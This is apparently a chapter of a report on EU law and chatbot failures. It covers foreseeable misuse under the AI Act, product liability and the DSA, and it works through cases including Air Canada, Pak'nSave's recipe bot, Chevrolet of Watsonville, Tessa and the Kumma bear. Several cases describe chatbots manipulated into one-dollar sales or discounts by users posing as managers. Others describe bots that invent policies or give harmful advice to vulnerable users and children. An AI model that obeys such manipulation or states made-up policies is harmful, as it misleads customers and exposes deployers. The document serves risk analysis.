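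The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by the start of December, so the wording of paragraph 12 may still change.

### One assistant, three descriptions

A general office assistant can summarise, translate, draft and compare documents. A manager at a customer's firm might paste in forty CVs and ask it for the five best candidates. The Act exempts some Annex III uses that involve only a narrow or preparatory task, but it never exempts systems that profile people, and ranking applicants normally involves profiling. The assistant's legal position therefore depends on how the company that sells it has described it.

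Suppose first that the company advertises "one assistant for everything you do at work" and its materials never mention hiring. Ranking applicants is feasible and easy to foresee, so under paragraph 12 it is part of the intended purpose. The manager has used the product as intended, and the company is the provider of a high-risk system. The same reasoning would apply to marking exams and scoring loan applications if the company has not excluded those uses either.

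The result is the same if the terms of service forbid use in hiring but the website offers a ready-made prompt for comparing candidates and a testimonial from a recruiter. The manager may never have seen the terms, and the prompt is much better evidence of what the company expected customers to do.

Finally, suppose the company offers the assistant for drafting, translation and meeting notes. Its terms, help pages and sales presentations all explicitly exclude recruitment, and none of its examples involves applicants. The manager's request is then a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the assistant is not high-risk on this ground. But Articles 9, 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems, so they do not require the company to address that misuse. The draft does not require the assistant to refuse the request either, since paragraph 12 is about how providers describe their systems.

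The responsibility may pass to the manager's firm. If the firm builds a standing tool on top of the assistant to rank applicants, it has given the system a new purpose and has probably become a provider under Article 25. It is less clear whether a manager who pastes in CVs one afternoon has changed the system's intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may answer this.

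### Objections

Industry made the main objection before the Act became law. In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, which *Time* published the following year, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) made a related criticism of a version of the bill that would have imposed high-risk duties on general-purpose systems because of their possible uses. They argued that developers could hardly analyse the risks of every such use and that the law should focus on concrete high-risk applications.

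Both objections predate the draft guidelines, but they apply to a company that sells an assistant for everything. Such a company would have to manage risks in hiring, education, credit and several other fields at once, with little knowledge of any of them. But the objections are weaker against paragraph 12 than against the earlier bill, because Annex III is a finite list and a company can avoid the duties by genuinely excluding the listed uses. The drawback is commercial, since the company would have to stop advertising the assistant for everything.

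In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects more generally that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive, and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time. Anyone who agrees has reason to dislike paragraph 12, which would bring more products under the same demands.

Article 3(12) bases the intended purpose on what the provider has specified, whereas paragraph 12 bases it partly on what the provider has failed to exclude. The Commission can reply that "for everything" is itself a specification that includes hiring. This seems fair when an advertisement makes that promise. It is harder to defend when a company has only released a capable model with a short, neutral description, and a court might not accept it in that case.

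Another objection is that the approach is too lenient. A supplier can exclude every high-risk use, know from its own data that customers ignore the exclusion, and still have no duties under Articles 9, 13 and 14. The draft addresses this only where the supplier's presentation encourages an excluded use.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's Official Journal published the new dates on 24 July 2026.

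A shortage of technical standards was one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard yet for the risk management that Article 9 requires.

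Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply need not meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. A CV-sorting tool with fixed software could remain exempt for years. For a chatbot, much will depend on whether a new model or a rewritten system prompt counts as a significant design change.

Some organisations, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, will have to assess how high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before they use them. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was asking for comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. A city council that wanted to rank applicants with AI would have to fill in the template.

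### A prohibition that covers foreseeable misuse

The Omnibus also added reasonably foreseeable misuse to one of the Act's prohibitions, which apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The EU has separately taken action over such images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

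A provider breaks the rule if generating this material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the rule, even without that intention, if the system's design or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

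According to a recital, adequate measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways. The European Parliament and Council list possible measures, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection systems. An organisation that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it does so to make such material.

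This idea of misuse is broader than the one CEN and CENELEC proposed, which left out bad faith and conduct the person knows to be unlawful. Many people who make these images know they are doing harm, and providers are still legally expected to plan for them. As with IEC's test for abnormal use, the answer depends on whether reasonable controls remain. Retraining an open model to remove its safeguards is probably a significant technical modification, but rewording a request is not.

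### Product safety and product liability

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products where no more specific EU safety rules apply. Under the AI Act, it serves as a safety net for AI systems that are not high-risk. The Regulation considers a product safe if it presents no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. It does not divide use into intended use and misuse, so asking a recipe chatbot about a mushroom could fall under those conditions even if the terms of use forbid it.

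Manufacturers must consider how a product is presented, who will use it, and whether its appearance could lead people to use it for something it wasn't designed for. They must pay particular attention to vulnerable consumers, such as children and older people, and to functions that learn or change. The Regulation also covers products meant for professionals if consumers are likely to use them. The main uncertainty for AI is what counts as a product, which the Regulation defines as an "item". A talking toy is clearly an item (though toys also have their own safety rules), but a chatbot on a website may not be.

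The new Product Liability Directive settles that point for compensation claims by expressly including software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, though in some complex cases a court can presume part of this. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health.

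Under the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of the product's reasonably foreseeable use. A recital says this use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the foreseeable behaviour of children. Unlike the AI Act, which treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, the Directive counts much of it as foreseeable use and applies the ordinary test of safety.

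A parent who asks a recipe chatbot whether yesterday's rice is safe for a toddler has a good argument that this use was not unreasonable, while an adult who spends an evening getting around the chatbot's safeguards has a poor one. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. This is the Directive's closest equivalent to the misuse defence in American lawsuits. Under the same recital, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer under the text box will not be enough on its own.

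Claims over chatbot advice face another obstacle, because the Directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive on a health column in an Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen Zeitung*. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was not part of the newspaper as a physical object. A chatbot company could similarly argue that a dangerous recipe is just bad information. The injured user could reply that the software generated the recipe while working as designed, so the fault is in the software. The user's argument seems stronger, since a chatbot's function is to produce answers, but no court has had the chance to apply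 the new Directive to this question.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

EU law has further rules for the largest services, and these rules do not depend on an intended purpose. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with stricter duties for those that reach at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine under this law on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

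OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties. It must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, also list independent audits, transparency reports and data access for outside researchers among the duties. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, puts the maximum fine at 6% of global annual revenue.

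The risk assessment has to cover how people use the service as well as how it is designed. OpenAI can't leave out a risk to teenagers just because its terms forbid what they were doing. However, these duties concern risks across society, so they do not require OpenAI to analyse every way one user might come to harm.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The designation is based on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. Stan cites a *Politico* report that the conversations remain largely uncovered. In Stan's example, the rules should apply when a user asks who the candidates are in a local election, but may not when the user discusses whom to vote for.

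Vermeulen and Lemoine are more optimistic. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the law requires OpenAI to assess "related systems" as well as the search engine. They see a case for treating the chat function as one of these systems. Lonely or ill people who rely on ChatGPT often do so in conversations that involve no search, so how far these rules protect them depends largely on whether the Commission accepts that argument.

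Under the Omnibus, when an AI system is part of a very large search engine or platform, or counts as one itself, its assessment starts with the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

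## Shop and airline chatbots: Air Canada, Pak'nSave and Chevrolet of Watsonville

A chatbot that answers fare questions or suggests recipes is not high-risk under the AI Act, so even in Europe its deployer largely decides how much misuse to plan for. Three such products, from Canada, New Zealand and the United States, went wrong in 2022 and 2023. Each had a narrow purpose but accepted any text, and each time a company put some of the blame on users. Air Canada's passenger had used the chatbot correctly. People who played with a supermarket's recipe bot and a car dealer's sales bot did misuse them, but in ways that were easy to predict.

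### A bereavement fare at Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that contradicted it. According to that page, the policy did not apply to requests made after travel.

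Moffatt booked a flight out for C$794.98 and, five days later, a flight back for C$845.38. An employee had said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. In February 2023, after Moffatt had spent months asking for a partial refund, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree, and Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

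In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the airline's website. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Finally, it relied on terms in its tariff, the contract between airline and passenger, but did not give the tribunal a copy of them.

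The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this. Rivers held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the policy page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of the website against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

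### Relying on the answer was correct use

The decision does not quote any description of the chatbot's purpose. When a maker supplies no such information, ISO's definition uses what people would generally expect, and an airline that puts a support chatbot on the site where it sells tickets is plainly offering it for questions about fares. Moffatt asked such a question and acted on the answer. Both were correct use, because people ask about refund rules so that they can act on what they are told.

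The chatbot's wrong answer was a malfunction, and Moffatt did not make a use error by not checking the linked page. IEC's definition of use error includes omissions, but an omission is an error only if the task included the step. The task here was to ask a question and follow the answer. The chatbot had given a complete instruction, with a form and a deadline, and nothing in it suggested that the customer still had something to check.

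Whether Air Canada classed the case as misuse or malfunction would affect its response. If it had recorded misuse, it would probably have added a warning to read the policy page. If it had recorded a malfunction, it would have corrected the answer, as its own representative proposed. The best control was to have the chatbot show the policy page's wording, so that the two could not differ. Failing that, the airline could have compared the chatbot's answers with its policies before launch and after every policy change. A disclaimer might have weakened Moffatt's legal claim, but it would not have given grieving customers the correct rule.

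The decision mentions no earlier complaints, but the airline had the page that contradicted the chatbot all along. An analyst listing a support chatbot's ordinary uses would soon have thought of a customer who asks about a refund rule and books based on the reply. This scenario belongs in the analysis of intended use. Device standards define harm in terms of health, property and the environment, so a deployer that borrows their method has to add financial loss.

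The Air Canada case is weaker evidence about generative AI than many accounts imply. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) uses it as an example of a system inventing a policy when it lacks information. The tribunal did not find that this happened, because Air Canada disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may well have come from a badly written script.

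Lawyers have also been cautious about the ruling. Sookman (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024) calls it an incremental development of the law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley told a mailing list that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). The ruling also leaves open whether an airline that produced its contract terms could win.

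In June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich rejected a similar argument about checking when it held Google liable for AI-written search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court held that a confident, self-contained answer is a statement in its own right. The injured parties were publishers rather than users, so the ruling does not settle when it is reasonable for a user to rely on an answer.

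### Household chemicals in a recipe bot

Pak'nSave, a New Zealand supermarket chain, launched its recipe bot in June 2023. PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023) describes it as a web tool that creates recipes from food people already have at home. Users typed in at least three ingredients, and the publicity encouraged them to experiment. FMCG Business' *Savey Meal-bot helps shoppers save money and slash food waste* praised recipes with less obvious ingredients, such as a tart made with Smarties, and quoted the advertising agency's creative director on results that were "unexpectedly hilarious and unexpectedly delicious".

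By August, people were entering non-food items. Liam Hehir, a political commentator, had seen some of the results on social media and wondered whether the bot had any safety checks, according to Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023). When he entered household cleaning products, the bot returned a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" that would have given off poisonous gas, and recommended serving it chilled. Other users got a recipe for a sandwich spread containing ant poison. Newshub did not report that anyone had been hurt.

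The supermarket's parent company, Foodstuffs, said some people had used the tool "inappropriately and not for its intended purpose", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom's Famous Mustard Gas*. It told Newshub that users had to confirm they were at least 18 and agree to use the bot only for recipes. The website also carried a warning that no human reviewed the recipes and that they might not be suitable for consumption.

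Hehir entered cleaning products on purpose, and Foodstuffs was right that they were outside the stated use. But this was reasonably foreseeable misuse rather than abnormal use, because Pak'nSave still had a reasonable control available. It soon removed the text box and had shoppers choose from a fixed list of ingredients, as The Decoder's *GPT grocery bot generating poison recipes* describes.

Foodstuffs told Newshub that its safeguards included rules to prevent the use of items that aren't ingredients, so the company had foreseen this misuse. But the safeguards didn't work, and a tester could probably have discovered this in an afternoon by entering a dozen household products. The Decoder reports that the bot ran on GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's own ChatGPT, using the same model, refused the same request as a health hazard.

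The pranksters were in little danger because they knew what they had typed. The more serious scenario involves someone who does not know, such as a child who finds a shared recipe or a person with dementia who copies the label of a bottle. An age-confirmation box does little to protect either of them. The company later undermined its own age limit by calling the bot "a great way to keep the kids entertained" in a press release before Christmas 2023, published on Scoop as *Ham-azing! PAK'nSAVE's Savey Meal-bot Gets A Christmassy Update*, although it also mentioned supervision by a grown-up. The release came too late to affect the stated use in August, but any risk analysis of the later version should have included children.

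### Replacing the text box with a list

A fixed list of ingredients is a design control, the first choice in IEC's order. Pak'nSave's original rules had to cover every dangerous thing people might type, including brand names and misspellings. With a list, the company only has to decide which ingredients to allow. If the list has 200 foods, users can choose three of them in about 1.3 million ways, but a reviewer needs to check only 200 items to be sure that no recipe starts from a cleaning product.

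The drawback of limiting users to a list is that they can't enter a food the company forgot. For this bot the drawback was small, since the most popular ingredients, according to FMCG Business, were potatoes, carrots, cheese, onions, pasta, rice and broccoli. The company could also extend the list, and by December it had added turkey, ham and pavlova. Pak'nSave kept the bot running until March 2025, by which time the bot had received 144,000 visits.

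But a list of foods cannot show how old the food is. A user who picks chicken and rice may have had both in the fridge for a week, and this is intended use for a tool that promises to use up leftovers. The list removed the chemicals that made the news, but the more ordinary risk of food poisoning remained. Pak'nSave would still have needed the bot to ask about storage, or to include storage advice in recipes with risky leftovers.

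Some support chatbots could use the same control. A menu item for bereavement fares that opened the policy page would have given Moffatt the right answer. Menus would work less well for a customer who has to describe a strange noise from a car.

### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealership in California. The chat window was labeled "powered by ChatGPT". To see how general the chatbot was, White asked it for a Python script, and it produced one, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). White's screenshots spread, and other people tried the chatbot too.

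One of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot how to respond and then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe. The chatbot agreed and called this "a legally binding offer — no takesies backsies", as quoted in Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*. Bakke's post got over 20 million views, according to Colombia One. Business Insider and Futurism both wrote that the offer was not binding.

The dealership was the deployer and had bought the chatbot from Fullpath, a software company. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers used it. He said that most people asked about things like a brake light or a service appointment, and that the pranks did not reflect "what normal shoppers do". He said the logs showed that people had been "at it for hours" and that the chatbot had resisted most of their attempts. Business Insider reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that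 the chatbot often refused.

Horwitz was probably right about normal shoppers, but under ISO's definition pranksters are users too. A low failure rate is also not enough for a public chatbot. Suppose each attempt to trick it has a 1 in 200 chance of working and people make 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. Pranksters also copy whatever worked for the last person, which improves their odds. The attempts are free, and a funny screenshot can reach a large audience. These problems had all appeared with the recipe bot four months earlier.

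The prank was not abnormal use either, because better controls were available. In The Autopian's tests about a day later (*Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*), Fullpath's chatbots on other dealers' sites refused every question that wasn't about cars. The same trick failed on Ford dealers' sites when Motor1 tried it (*We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*). An analyst listing a sales chatbot's tasks would very quickly have thought of a customer asking for a lower price, and soon after of one asking for an absurd price.

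### How to rank a prank

Someone was almost certain to get some dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a car for one dollar, and the prank did very little harm. Fullpath shut down the chatbot on the dealer's site, and Gizmodo Australia observed that the chatbot had done nothing irreversible. If the dealership ranked its scenarios by severity, as the FDA does, the prank would belong near the bottom. The dealership should still add a simple control, such as a rule that only a salesperson can make an offer, but it should not spend much of its testing time on this scenario.

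Publicity makes this ranking hard to keep to. A team that ranked its scenarios by potential embarrassment would put the one-dollar car far above a wrong refund rule, even though the wrong rule costs customers money and the chatbot may give it to everyone who asks the same question. Embarrassment does hurt a business, so a deployer can record it, but it should do so separately from harm to users.

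Pranks are also not always low in severity. The people who typed cleaning products into a recipe bot were joking, much like those who haggled over the Tahoe, but somebody could have drunk the result. Severity depends on what could happen if a person acted on the reply, even if the prompt was a joke.

A less famous exchange at the same dealership was arguably a greater risk. A busy salesperson might well accept the resulting deal by mistake, which nobody would do with a one-dollar sale. The Decoder reported that Colin Fraser pretended to be a manager and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The chatbot then cut the price of a used Chevrolet Trax by 7%, from $18,633 to $17,300, and included extras such as a weekend at a resort.

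### A plausible price in Toronto

In 2026, a chatbot at another dealership offered a plausible but mistaken price without anyone tricking it. Zack Giacomelli's BMW needed major repairs, so he asked BMW Toronto, which had sold him the car, whether it would buy it back. Harris (2026), in *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot*, reports that he received a sympathetic text from the chatbot, "Quinn", which asked about the car. Quinn then offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan. When he asked for C$28,000, Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable", according to The Autopian.

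A salesperson then phoned to withdraw the offer and explained that Quinn was a chatbot, which Giacomelli had not realised (The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*). The chatbot had apparently confused the loan balance with the purchase price (Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe*, 2026). The dealership offered C$20,000 instead, but reinstated the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

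UCDA, an association of used-car dealers, believes there was no enforceable contract because Giacomelli made a counteroffer instead of accepting. The association represents dealers, but its argument is plausible. Moffatt had already relied on the chatbot when paying for flights, whereas Giacomelli still had his car.

Whatever the legal position, Giacomelli had used the chatbot correctly. The dealership used the chatbot, Quinn, to deal with people who wanted to sell a car, and Giacomelli answered its questions and haggled a little, as sellers do. The figure was not absurd enough to warn him, and he thought he was texting a person, so he had no reason to be wary of a chatbot.

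The dealership could have learned from many earlier cases, including the Air Canada ruling and Fraser's discount. In April 2025, an AI support agent called "Sam" had also told users of Cursor, a coding tool, that a new policy was logging them out when they switched devices. No such policy existed, and Fortune reported a wave of cancellations. Anyone at BMW Toronto who listed "make an offer" among the chatbot's tasks could have asked what would happen if the offer was wrong, even if they might not have guessed that it would mistake a loan balance for a price. The dealership could then have let Quinn collect the car's details and left the price to a salesperson.

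## Products built on a supplier's model: the Tessa helpline and the Kumma toy bear

When pranksters got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a car for a dollar, the chatbot's supplier shut it down, and little harm followed. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) and the toy company FoloToy had more vulnerable users and just as little control over the model. NEDA, an American non-profit, offered a chatbot called Tessa that another company ran. FoloToy, based in Singapore, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on an OpenAI model.

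### Tessa's original program and its trial

A research team built Tessa with funding from NEDA. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based program for adult women at risk of developing an eating disorder. Rule-based means that the chatbot chose from a limited set of replies that people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said they chose this design because AI was not ready for these users, and that it meant Tessa "couldn't go off the rails" (Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023)).

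The program consisted of eight conversations of about ten minutes each, condensed from an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers tested it in a randomised trial with American women at risk of an eating disorder, whose average age was 21. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, a paper on a similar chatbot, reports that the program reduced the women's concerns about their weight and shape and showed potential for preventing eating disorders. The trial is good evidence about the effect of those eight conversations on those women, but much weaker evidence about their effect on people who already have an eating disorder and come looking for help.

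Prewritten replies can also go wrong. When one user told Tessa that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, it replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites this exchange and argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included a proprietary AI algorithm. Either way, reviewing every reply in advance doesn't ensure that the software will use each one at the right moment.

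### Weight-loss advice from an eating-disorder chatbot

NEDA had offered Tessa for free since February 2022, according to a *WIRED* article in the AI Incident Database. Cass, a company that makes mental-health chatbots, ran Tessa. During 2022, Cass made what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade", which included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

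In March 2023, Thompson told volunteers that NEDA was closing its helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and would "begin to pivot" to technology that included Tessa. She later said that the closure and the use of Tessa were separate decisions, and that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could replace human contact. But tens of thousands of people had contacted the helpline each year, and NEDA could expect some of them to try the chatbot instead.

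Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in May. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, its suggestions included "healthy eating habits", so she asked for details. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Gizmodo reported that the psychologist Alexis Conason got the same kind of advice. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots.

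### Ordinary questions from the intended users

NEDA had promoted Tessa as a "meaningful prevention resource" for people struggling with eating disorders. Maxwell belonged to that group and asked Tessa a very ordinary question, so this was correct use and the advice was a malfunction. Cass reported unusual activity that suggested an attack by malicious actors or bots, according to a *VentureBeat* article in the AI Incident Database. Even if there was an attack, Maxwell got the advice without using any trick.

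The same advice would be unremarkable for many adults. Maxwell said the advice might "sound benign to the general listener", but that a focus on losing weight feeds an eating disorder. A supplier that tested its model on the general public could therefore have passed these replies as safe. NEDA knew the risk, since its policy already ruled out such content, but it says it did not know that Tessa could write anything new.

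NEDA had some warning. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had told her to eat fruit instead of "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording was quickly removed. Rauws said this text was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA had reason to know about generated replies before Maxwell used Tessa. Even on NEDA's account, Tessa had sent a user a message that its designers did not recognise, which was reason enough to ask Cass what had changed.

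NEDA said that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that it had seen nothing similar. An earlier statement, which The Washington Times (2023) reported, put the number at more than 2,500. Neither figure is very reassuring, because NEDA did not say how many of these people used Tessa after the upgrade, how many asked it open questions, or whether anyone read the replies.

The best control was to keep Tessa to its eight conversations, with no generated replies. NEDA could also have insisted on approving every change, or delayed promoting Tessa until someone had tested the current version. A team using the device method would have listed the scenario almost immediately, because asking for help is the main task of the main users, and NEDA already recognised diet advice as a hazard. However, if the team believed every reply was prewritten, it might have marked the risk as controlled, which would have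 been correct only for the earlier version.

The trial had the same limitation because it tested replies that experts had written for women at risk, and Maxwell received a reply that no expert had read. Even if Cass had left all eight conversations unchanged, the trial would have provided no evidence about the new feature.

### Kumma in short and long conversations

Deliberate testing revealed Kumma's faults. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, compared the $99 bear with two other AI toys, a small robot called Miko 3 and Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, which has no connection with xAI's chatbot. The researchers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They raised the mature topics early in some conversations, and also in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour.

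Running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while also advising them to ask an adult. When they asked about mature topics early in a conversation, it tended to give some information and change the subject. In longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced new ones itself, including role play between teachers and students. After one researcher mentioned "kink", Kumma listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. When the researchers switched the bear to a Mistral model, it explained step by step how to light a match.

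Murray and colleagues do not report how often any of this happened, and they note that the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions. They also concede that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex the way they did. That limits what the most explicit conversations show, but any young child might ask where the matches are.

OpenAI had warned in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The other toys show that a toy maker could reduce this risk. Miko 3 kept little or nothing from one prompt to the next, so a long conversation with it was more like a series of short ones. This made it a duller companion, but also made its conversations less likely to escalate. Curio's rocket also kept to its limits in longer conversations. It would talk about dying gloriously in battle in Norse mythology, but when a researcher asked whether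 a Norse warrior would have weapons, it steered the conversation back to make-believe.

FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma but advertised it as "the perfect friend for both kids and adults", according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), so its stated users included children. The bear's reply is a malfunction whether a child is using the toy correctly, by asking where something is kept, or at worst misusing it in a readily predictable way, by repeating a rude word from school and carrying on because the bear keeps answering.

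None of this was abnormal use, because FoloToy had several controls available. It could have chosen another model, added a stricter filter, shortened the bear's memory or removed the menu that let users switch models. Its analysts would have thought of matches by listing things that children ask adults to find. OpenAI's warning should have led them to consider conversations that drift. They would not have needed to predict the particular role plays.

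### Suspension, return and retests

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its report, and FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys. After that, parents had no reliable way to find out which model the bear used. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy resumed sales later in November, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review", and its customer portal offered OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 models. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore took this as a sign that the suspension was over, but OpenAI told PIRG in 2026 that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

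The bear had improved when PIRG tested it again in December 2025. It no longer taught users how to light matches or discussed kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. In PIRG's November 2026 tests of seven toys, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they were long (Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026)). These tests show that the bear's behavior could be improved, but not whether the new models or the new safeguards made the difference, because FoloToy had changed both.

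Another company's repair failed. In 2025, PIRG also got sexually explicit answers from a plastic bunny that Alilo markets for children as young as three. Alilo said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review", but the bunny gave explicit answers again in 2026. Its filters, like Kumma's in 2025, became less reliable as conversations went on. Both companies had announced a thorough review, so only retesting could show whether each repair had worked.

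### Models for adults in toys for children

OpenAI told PIRG that it does not allow anyone under 13 to use its models. Yet it lets toy companies build products on them for younger children. Its policies require these companies to "keep minors safe" and avoid exposing them to age-inappropriate content. OpenAI also gives developers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations.

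The arrangement is defensible in principle because ChatGPT's age limit applies to a product with few restrictions on its topics, and a toy maker can add restrictions that make the same model suitable for a younger audience. But somebody has to check that the toy maker has done so. Landymore reported in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG tested how developers sign up with five suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models or whether their product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use it.

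R.J. Cross, a PIRG researcher, says the suppliers are leaving child safety to "unvetted third parties". That criticism is fair, but it doesn't excuse the toy makers. A company that puts a model meant for adults in a teddy bear should take the supplier's age limit as a sign that nobody may have tested the model for use by young children.

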